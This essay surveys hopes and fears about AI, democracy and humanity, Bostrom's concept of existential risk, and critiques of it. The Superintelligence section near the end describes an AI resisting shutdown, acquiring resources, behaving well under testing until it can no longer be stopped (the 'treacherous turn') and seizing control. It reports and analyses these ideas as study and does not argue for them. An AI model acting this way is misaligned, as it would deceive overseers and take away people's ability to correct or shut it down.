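# Dystopian and utopian scenarios for AI, democracy and humanity, and Bostrom's idea of existential risk

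## What are the hopes and fears about AI, democracy and humanity?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do tasks people need their minds for, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. It has inspired great hopes and fears since it began. Optimists expect AI to end disease, poverty and drudgery, while pessimists fear that it will end democratic self-government or kill everyone. The worst of these fears is usually called existential risk, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that covers human extinction and any other disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

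Much of the argument is about machines that nobody has built. People with different machines in mind can easily misunderstand each other, so the definitions come first.

### The machines

In *AI vs. Democracy*, the political scientist Ivana Damnjanović (2025) uses a European Commission expert group's definition of AI as systems that analyse their surroundings and act, with some autonomy, to reach particular goals. This definition is broad enough to include both a film recommender and a machine that could run a country.

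Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Damnjanović uses a stricter definition, under which an AGI can perform any task a human can, and she notes that other writers would count only tasks with economic value. A system could meet one of these definitions years before another, which is one reason people disagree about how close AGI is. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

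Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers or humanity intend. These intentions can differ, which creates a political problem. An AI that reliably does what a dictator wants is aligned with its owner but with few other people.

The idea that machines might quickly surpass people is older than the personal computer. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*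 (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge objected that Good had not taken the idea far enough, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Bill Joy brought a broader warning to general readers in the magazine *Wired* with *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), which argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter atom by atom) could all produce things that copy themselves out of control. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Bostrom's work from 2002 onwards defined the worry and argued for it systematically, and from 2014 Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others publicised it in newspapers.

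Good's machine still seemed distant in 2025, when Damnjanović judged that the field was very far from the all-round, smarter-than-human machines of popular culture. She classed every AI application then in use as narrow, meaning that it did one task or a few related ones. She included generative AI, which writes text and makes pictures, because she considers its generality an illusion. She grants that chatbots have for some time passed Alan Turing's test, which counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's, but she denies that this makes them intelligent in any meaningful way. Her judgment may not fit later systems. She also repeats a running joke that AI is "what hasn't been done yet", because people stop using the name for whatever already works.

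### Two different losses

Democracy here means government that citizens can choose, criticise and remove, through free and fair elections and protected rights. Damnjanović takes her account of it from the American political theorist Robert Dahl, who starts from the principle that each person's interests deserve equal consideration and that citizens must be able to take an effective part in decisions. A modern state puts this into practice through institutions that provide broad inclusion, personal autonomy, free expression and access to alternative sources of information. Dahl calls a state with enough of these a polyarchy, though he does not set an exact threshold. A country can therefore keep holding elections while it gradually ceases to qualify as a polyarchy.

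Democracy and humanity can each be lost without the other, though warnings about AI often mention them together, as if one disaster would destroy both.

Shahar Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, describes a threat to democracy in which a ruthless few control robot armies without compassion and propaganda tailored to every individual. Billions of people could live through that, perhaps even comfortably, but they would have no way to remove their rulers and, in Avin's version, no hope of revolution.

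Humanity could also be destroyed without the political system failing first. In the other dystopia that Avin sketches, a superintelligence's relentless pursuit of its goal makes the planet uninhabitable. This could happen because a company in a well-run democracy failed to align the machine it built, and the courts could remain independent and the press free until the end. In Joy's example, a laboratory accident releases self-copying microscopic machines that destroy the living world. Extinction would end democracy too, but a watchdog that tracked only the health of elections would have had no warning.

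The loss of democracy can also lead to the loss of most of humanity. Joy's essay reproduces a long passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which turned out to have been written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and describes two possible outcomes. In the first, people let the machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A milder one might use propaganda to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity dies out, and a kindly one would keep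 people fed, occupied and about as free as domestic animals. In this second outcome, democracy is lost first, and whether most people survive then depends on how the elite chooses to treat them.

Damnjanović argues that democracy would be in danger even from a superintelligence that wanted to preserve it. Dahl defended democracy against guardianship, the rule of the wise over everyone else. She argues that most of his arguments would no longer hold if the guardian were a superintelligence, because it would know so much more than the citizens. Adults do not let children vote, and a superintelligence might see no more reason to let adults vote. She calls the debate speculative, and she may give too much weight to the machine's knowledge, since knowing more than the citizens does not give it a right to rule them, but democracy could still end under a well-meaning ruler.

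*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) splits the endpoints further, into literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Permanent disempowerment falls between the two losses above, because people survive but neither they nor anyone they elect has a say in what happens.

Distinguishing the two losses matters in practice because preventing one can make the other more likely. Perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger that machines seize power for themselves, but it is also what an aspiring dictator would want.

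### Scenarios and forecasts

All of these stories are scenarios, which are descriptions of a course of events that could happen, with no probability attached. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or date that someone can later check.

Good and Joy each offered both a scenario and a forecast. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. In 2000, Joy judged that the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", the machines in his laboratory-accident scenario, was quite likely within twenty years, but it had not happened by 2020. These failed forecasts don't refute the scenarios. The intelligence explosion is still a coherent description of something that could happen, though a coherent description isn't evidence that it will. Mistaking a detailed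 scenario for a likely one is probably more common than rejecting a scenario because a forecast failed.

Avin's survey of ways to think about AI's future concludes that no tool can predict it reliably. Experts' predictions tend to fare poorly, which he attributes to biases, partial perspectives, trends that change direction or jump, and hidden feedback. He thinks scenarios can widen the range of futures that people prepare for, but they can also narrow it. Avin borrows the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "half pipe of doom" for a debate that considers only the two extremes and leaves the large space between them unexplored. The Week's *Future of generative AI* describes one possibility between the extremes, the technology writer Kevin Kelly's "protopia", in which machines get a little better each year, as cars became faster and safer over half a century.

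### How a hope turns into a fear

Utopian and dystopian visions of AI have more in common than they seem to. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about intelligent machines for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They identified four hopes, each linked to a parallel fear by the question of control.

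The fear of inhumanity accompanies the hope of immortality. Kurzweil hoped that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robotic technology, and Joy asked how likely they would be to remain themselves, or even human.

The hope for ease is paired with the fear of obsolescence, since a machine that takes over a worker's drudgery also lets the employer do without the worker. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) mentions older stories, including E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity worships a machine and depends on it for everything until it fails.

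Gratification is the hope that AI will satisfy people's desires. The corresponding fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to each other. In an early example from 1816, E. T. A. Hoffmann wrote about a young man who falls in love with a beautiful automaton and goes mad after discovering what she is.

The hope of using AI to dominate enemies comes with the fear that AI will rise up against its makers. In Greek legend, the bronze giant Talos guarded Crete by throwing stones at pirates. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters.

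Cave and Dihal conclude that the hopes contain "inherent instabilities", because the conditions that would fulfil them also make a dystopia possible. This argument is convincing for ease and dominance, where the ability people want is also the one that threatens them. It is weaker for immortality, because a drug that slows ageing would lengthen lives without turning anyone into a machine.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report a survey that helps show whether ordinary people see the connection. They presented the eight ideas in random order, without labelling them as hopes or fears, to a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

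| Hope | Excited / concerned | Paired fear | Excited / concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 25% / 21% | Inhumanity | 8% / 38% |
| Ease | 29% / 13% | Obsolescence | 8% / 51% |
| Gratification | 11% / 30% | Alienation | 8% / 51% |
| Dominance | 17% / 34% | Uprising | 7% / 45% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they pleased. Gratification is the more striking of the two, because its wording described a perfect friend who was always ready to listen and mentioned no drawback. Cave and colleagues infer that many respondents recognised the underlying scenario and reacted to that. They may be right, but the survey can't rule out a general dislike of AI, which would produce much the same numbers. The researchers also admit that their wordings for obsolescence and alienation overlapped. The survey predates the chatbots that have since given millions of people something like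 this artificial friend.

None of the four fears is the loss of self-government, which is a gap for a study of democracy. The closest item is the hope for dominance, which Cave and colleagues describe as power over others. If that hope came true, the people under that power would be in a dystopia even without an uprising of machines.

*The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears and hopes about AI that 330 people, chosen to represent the US population, named themselves. Fewer jobs was by far the most common fear, with 144 mentions, while AI becoming uncontrollable had 49. The most common hope was better social services, such as medicine, with 74 mentions, and 22 answers expressed the hope that AI would create jobs. The end of democracy was not a separate theme. The closest themes were irresponsible use of AI by countries or businesses, with 66 mentions, and the spread of misinformation,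 with 55.

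## What does Bostrom mean by an existential risk?

The term began as one category in a table of risks in Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The table sorts risks by scope (how many people are in danger) and intensity (how badly each of them would be harmed).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
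| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster kills them or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of the life they hoped for. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include a life sentence in prison and the permanent enslavement of a people, so a disaster can be terminal without killing anyone. An existential risk is a terminal risk to everyone. If it came about, it would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

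Bostrom also uses the word "risk" in a particular way. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, there was some concern among its builders that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but nobody could be sure of that beforehand, so Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk that people created. A danger exists, in this sense, wherever the available evidence can't exclude it. That makes it easy for a scenario to qualify as a risk, and the label alone doesn't show how large the risk is. (Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion.)

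### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom divides existential disasters into four classes and takes two of their names from T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends.

A bang is sudden extinction, through an accident or a deliberate act. Bostrom ranked eleven possible bangs in rough order of probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The programmers had mistakenly made a step towards the goal into the goal itself. Bostrom thought it extremely unlikely that people would fight a conventional war against robots of roughly human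 ability, as they do in films.

In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives. The causes he lists include exhausted resources and a world government that stops technological progress. He doesn't list AI separately, but in a footnote he considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back forever. He doubts that this would be a crunch, because a machine capable of it would probably count as a form of posthumanity itself.

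A shriek is a posthuman world that achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. AI matters most in this category. A flawed superintelligence might take over and carry out the faulty goals it was given. An "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer, might improve itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind, and then prevent them from following. A third scenario is a "repressive totalitarian global regime".

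In a whimper, which takes longer, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things people value. In the AI version, which Bostrom outlines in an appendix, digital minds could evolve much faster than animals do because they could copy themselves almost instantly. Minds that spent resources on hobbies, his term for things with no economic payoff, would lose ground to minds that didn't. The winners might not even be conscious. A tax on the minds without hobbies could protect the others, but only if no society could opt out and outcompete the rest. Bostrom therefore suggests that the only remedy may be a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. He adds that it could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and could contain many independent groups.

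In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced these classes with a more orderly set based on "technological maturity", meaning capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level.

- Human extinction happens before humanity reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never gets there. Civilisation might collapse and not recover, level off, or collapse and recover again and again.
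- Flawed realization means that humanity gets there in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- Subsequent ruination means that humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Bostrom's main AI example of a flawed realization is a future in which machines replace people but have no conscious experience. Such a world might be very rich, but nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth. He also moved ruinous competition among machine intelligences into this class, having previously classed it as a whimper. Subsequent ruination mainly covers threats such as hostile aliens, and Bostrom thinks people alive now can influence it only by getting the earlier stages right.

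### Where democracy comes in

Democracy is not part of either definition. Bostrom would count the loss of democracy as an existential catastrophe only if it were worldwide and permanent, and drastically limited what humanity could become.

The totalitarian regime among the shrieks meets all three conditions. It is an intolerant world government that is stable and chooses to realise only a small part of the good that a posthuman world could contain. Bostrom explains how a small group might create it by controlling the first superintelligence and selecting its goals. If that superintelligence became powerful enough to take over the world, everyone's future might reflect the peculiar values of its owners or designers. A crunch can also be political, for example if a fundamentalist movement came to rule the world and used advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible.

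Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable, because humanity as a whole could eventually recover from either. He calls both extremely horrible and notes that such a regime could be terminal for persecuted groups.

Permanence matters so much because Bostrom counts what a disaster takes from the future as well as what it does to people at the time. If people could live on Earth for another billion years, a ten-year tyranny would take up one part in a hundred million of that time, while a permanent one would take up all of it, even though the two might be equally cruel in any given year. A world government would also be harder to overthrow than the historical Reich, because it would face no outside armies like those that destroyed the Reich.

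This way of ranking disasters is hard to apply in practice. People living under a new global dictatorship can't know whether it will last ten years or forever, so they can't place it in the table. They can only judge how likely it is to last. A regime that turned out to be endurable could still have carried a serious existential risk at the start, just as the first atomic test did.

The ranking also gives little weight to the suffering caused by even the worst wars and plagues. Bostrom acknowledges how tragic they were for the people affected, but writes that for humankind as a whole they are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Self-government does not count for its own sake either. If Damnjanović's well-meaning superintelligence ruled forever and gave people wonderful lives, the end of democracy might not be a disaster under Bostrom's definition. Someone who thinks people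 have a right to govern themselves, however well a machine would do it, would have to object to that future on other grounds.

Some of Bostrom's proposed remedies could also threaten democracy. In the journal version of the 2002 paper, Bostrom says that respect for national sovereignty is not a legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. He would permit a powerful state or coalition to strike first, as a last resort, to stop the spread of a technology that could destroy the world. He wants people to discuss the morality of this in advance, partly because democracies find it hard to act decisively without public support. He also favours better surveillance technology, provided that citizens can monitor the agencies that use it.

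By 2013 Bostrom was more worried that governments could use speculative alarms to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and restrictions on civil liberties. He also warned that monitoring the entire world population to stop dangerous individuals would, without adequate safeguards, create its own risk of a permanent totalitarian regime.

### The expected-value argument

The 2013 paper contains Bostrom's best-known argument for giving priority to reducing existential risk. It builds on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second would end human history, which could otherwise continue for far longer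 than it has so far.

Bostrom put numbers on this. He assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. The last assumption is an impersonal view, on which all possible future lives count. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At least a billion people could live sustainably on Earth, which should remain habitable for at least another billion years. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of normal length.
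2. A millionth of one percentage point is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8.
3. Cutting existential risk by that much is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, which is a hundred million.

This is the cautious version, since it leaves out space travel and digital minds. Including both, Bostrom estimates that the future could hold at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he says, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs give 10^30, so the printed figure is ten billion times too small, though the error hardly affects the argument.

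Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a large enough benefit can outweigh almost any improbability. Bostrom admits that very small probabilities and infinite values raise unresolved problems. A more ordinary problem is that nobody can measure whether a treaty or a research grant lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point or raises it by the same amount. With stakes this large, getting the direction wrong would do as much harm as success would do good.

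### The maxipok rule

Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called maxipok, under which people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He says the rule is meant to help people set priorities and isn't absolute, because there are other moral aims. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can eliminate existential risk, the worst case is always the end of the world, and under maximin everyone should be "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

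Maxipok ignores differences between one acceptable future and another. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) tests this with a hypothetical case in which terrorists can make weapons capable of killing everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to zero, but the new government locks in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. The expected value is 95% of a good future with the world government and 99% without it. Anyone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because the 5% loss is permanent but not drastic.

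Bostrom has conceded that the concept is most useful when likely futures fall sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they are spread evenly between. He also suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* counters that an immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care. A commenter in the forum discussion *Against Maxipok* defended the rule by suggesting that most events that lock in a bad future would leave it less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. That may be true of a harsh dictatorship, but the defence doesn't cover the milder world government in the example, and mild, permanent losses of freedom seem easier to sell to voters than harsh ones.

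### Whose potential?

Bostrom's definition depends heavily on the word "potential", which can seem to assume a contested ideal. In his 2002 scheme, humanity suffers a "crunch" if it never becomes posthuman, even if only because the technology proves too difficult. By this definition, it would be an existential disaster if billions of healthy, free and peaceful people lived on Earth until the sun made it uninhabitable, but none of them were ever enhanced. Many people would call that future a triumph. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* accepts this consequence and says the term should normally cover a future that stops progressing, even if billions of people have good lives in it.

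Other critics challenge the ideal itself. Crary (2023) endorses the charge that the movement behind longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future matter most, has enriched itself by indulging the "techno-utopian fantasies" of its rich donors. She criticizes the movement and its money more than Bostrom's definition. Even if she is right about the donors, their motives show only that supporters of an enhanced future may want it for reasons besides the argument, not that such a future would be bad.

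Bostrom replies in the 2013 paper that technological maturity requires only that advanced technologies be available, not that a civilisation use all of them. He also says that an existential catastrophe isn't bad by definition. This makes the peaceful, unenhanced world less of a problem for him, because he can classify it as permanent stagnation without calling it bad. But this second reply weakens maxipok, since a rule for avoiding all existential catastrophes needs some reason to think that they are bad.

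Bostrom's best reply is that people may be badly confused about what a good future would be, so they should preserve and improve their ability to find out and act on what they learn. Extinction or permanent tyranny would destroy that ability. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everybody agreed on a wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that only looked best at the time.

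This reply is persuasive because it doesn't require anyone to want a posthuman future. It also makes self-government more important than the definitions do, since people who can change their minds and remove their rulers keep more options open. Unlike the subjects of a permanent regime, a society that freely declined enhancement could reconsider later. But the reply can't support the figure of 10^52 lives, which still depends on a particular view of what the future is for.

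In the 2002 paper, Bostrom shows that what counts as an existential risk depends heavily on that view. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died first. Bostrom left open whether a desirable future has to meet that condition.

Later philosophers have kept working on the definition. Toby Ord, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, keeps the disputed word "humanity" and defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He adds that naming humanity isn't meant to exclude the value of the environment or other animals. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether lost expected value would be a better test than lost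 potential. The two tests can give different results. For example, if humanity had only a small chance of settling the galaxy, losing that chance could wipe out most of the future's expected value without changing anyone's daily life.

### What if the danger never passes?

Bostrom multiplies a small cut in risk by the whole of a billion-year future. Thorstad (2023) objects in *High risk, low reward* that if the danger stays high, humanity will probably not survive to see most of those years. The objection is awkward for Bostrom because it accepts his ethics, including the assumption that future lives count as much as present ones.

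Thorstad begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. An action reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. Its value follows in three lines:

1. Without the action, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.
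2. With the action, the chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − *r* to 1 − *r* + *fr*, so the future is worth *v*(1 − *r* + *fr*)/*r*.
3. The gain is the difference, *v*(*fr*)/*r* = *fv*.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is 20% or 2% per century. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also shortens the future they can expect if they survive, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing all of this century's risk gains one century's worth of value. At a risk of 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four centuries like this one.

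Bostrom's cautious example depends heavily on the level of risk in later centuries. A billion people living for a century amount to about a billion hundred-year lives. If every century carries a 20% risk, lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point adds an expected 10^-8 × 10^9 ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives. To reach a figure close to Bostrom's hundred million, the risk would have to fall after this century to around one in ten million per century.

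Some obvious changes to the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century rises linearly, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth half the value of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth four and a half times the present century's value. If the risk starts at 20%, even an action that cut it by 10% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

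What could rescue the argument is a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The idea comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for *N* centuries and then drops to a much lower level. Thorstad's formula gives these values for cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries like the present one:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
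|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The gain becomes large only if the danger is short and the period afterwards is very safe. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend to one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

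In the 2013 paper, Bostrom argued that humanity would become safer because space colonies would protect it from disasters on one planet, a mature civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligence would help it foresee trouble. Thorstad doubts that space colonies would offer enough protection. They would protect well against asteroids, but a few settlers on Mars probably could not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth. He also doubts that growing wisdom or wealth would be enough. For instance, a united humanity would have more reason to invest in safety than separate nations do, but several nations already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so unity would multiply their incentive by no more than twenty.

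The model treats every existential disaster as extinction, so it leaves out a permanent tyranny in which people live on. Thorstad expects that including such cases wouldn't make reducing the risk more important. He objects to the astronomical figures, but grants that some efforts to reduce the risk may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today.

The largest gap is that Thorstad sets aside, in a footnote, the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Bostrom's case depends most on this possibility, because few other developments could plausibly make the world so much safer so soon. But such an entity would be a singleton, and people would have to get its goals and governance right before it became too strong to replace.

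## Why does Bostrom think a superintelligence could take control from humanity?

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that it would be very hard to give such an entity good goals, and that failing could cost humanity control of its future. The argument has five premises:

1. Machines can become far more intelligent than people.
2. An intelligent machine can have almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
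3. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep itself running and gather resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. Machine intelligence could rise so fast that one system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
5. Good behaviour in tests doesn't prove good goals, because a machine with bad goals would have reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops pretending the treacherous turn.

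In Bostrom's argument, orthogonality and instrumental convergence explain why a superintelligence would have a motive to take control, a fast rise in its abilities would give it the means, and the treacherous turn explains why nobody would intervene. He considers disaster a plausible default, though not a certainty, if people build a superintelligence before they know how to choose its goals.

### Can machines become smarter than people?

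Bostrom thinks a digital mind would have advantages that no brain can match. Its owners could copy it, edit it and give it more memory and faster processors. He also suspects that people overestimate the range of human intelligence, and that the gap between a dunce and Einstein may be small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence.

The forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that the book's biggest problem is that Bostrom barely discusses what intelligence is. If intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a machine could be superhuman at mathematics and still be very bad at running a conspiracy.

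The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question how far AI can surpass human ability. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) has become the best-known alternative to Bostrom's view. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on what people can do. In chess the limit is computation, so computers win easily, but Narayanan thinks most tasks are different. Writing has its own limits that more computation doesn't remove, and medical research depends on knowledge that nobody has yet.

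Narayanan and Kapoor have made this claim testable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) repeats their predictions that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that people didn't evolve on the African savannah to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability was never fixed by biology, because it includes every tool people have mastered, and AI is one of them.

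Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the prediction about persuading people to act against their interests. But it suggests that skilled people were further from the limits of persuasion than Narayanan and Kapoor supposed.

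### Could a brilliant machine have a foolish goal?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that intelligence and goals are separate, so a very intelligent being might keep a pointless or cruel goal that many people would expect it to be wise enough to abandon. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. Nearly every point represents a possible mind. There are a few exceptions: a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated set of goals, and a clever mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. But a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

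One objection is that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom first cites David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. His reply doesn't depend on Hume, though, because by "intelligence" he means only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and so prefers agony next Tuesday to a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

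This protects the thesis partly by definition. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, mentions that general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would count against the thesis if the machine also had some moral motivation. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. That seems right, but it leaves open which of these agents companies will build.

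Real AI systems also may not have final goals at all. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) observes that Bostrom's book never defines "final goal", and that his answers to critics depend on the possibility of goals that stay fixed and override everything else. Most people don't have goals like that. Developers don't write one into a language model either, because they train it by adjusting an enormous number of internal values until the output improves.

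Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this makes the danger worse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what the systems end up pursuing. They compare training to evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweetness because it led them to energy-rich food. People later invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. An AI could likewise acquire preferences that fit its training but lead to very different behavior once it has more options. The analogy is weakened by the fact that developers can examine a system and retrain it, while evolution involved no plan or checking. But it addresses the main gap in the orthogonality thesis, which is about what minds are possible and not what training tends to produce.

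### Why would it want survival and resources?

A machine that doesn't fear death might still resist being switched off, because it couldn't finish its task afterwards. Self-preservation is one of five intermediate goals that Bostrom lists, developing earlier work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. An agent also has reason to prevent changes to its final goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources.

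Bostrom's most famous illustration is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It might destroy people without hating them, because they could threaten its plans and their bodies contain matter it could use. Limiting the number of paperclips might not help. Bostrom imagines a machine told to make just 32, which then keeps gathering resources to recheck that it has made 32. These examples show that a harmless-sounding goal can be dangerous in a powerful enough machine, but not that anyone is likely to build a machine with such a goal, or that it could become powerful enough to act this way.

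Instrumental reasons also depend on circumstances. Bostrom says that an agent without advanced technology may find that gathering more resources takes more effort than it is worth, and that rivals may already hold all the valuable ones. He also says an agent might deliberately change its own goals to win others' trust, for instance by making it a final goal to keep its promises. An AI that people can still switch off could easily do better by cooperating. The convergence thesis therefore supports a claim about takeover only when combined with the premise about a decisive advantage.

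### How fast could it happen?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of the rise with a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. Good's intelligence explosion could happen if the machine itself supplied much of the optimization power.

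A small example shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Let a system have an intelligence, *I*, of 1 at the point where it contributes as much to its own improvement as its human developers do. Their effort then stays constant while the machine's grows in step with *I*, so the total effort is proportional to 1 + *I*. There are three cases to compare:

- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises (1/*I*), the monthly gain is 0.0385 × (1 + *I*) × *I*.
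- If recalcitrance stays at 1, the monthly gain is 0.0385 × (1 + *I*).
- If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence (*I*), the monthly gain is 0.0385 × (1 + *I*) ÷ *I*.

All three start at the same pace, about 7.7% a month, but they soon separate.

| Recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 7.5 months | 15.5 months | Just under 18 months |
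| Constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13.5 years |
| Rises | 15.4 months | 15.8 years | About 2,150 years |

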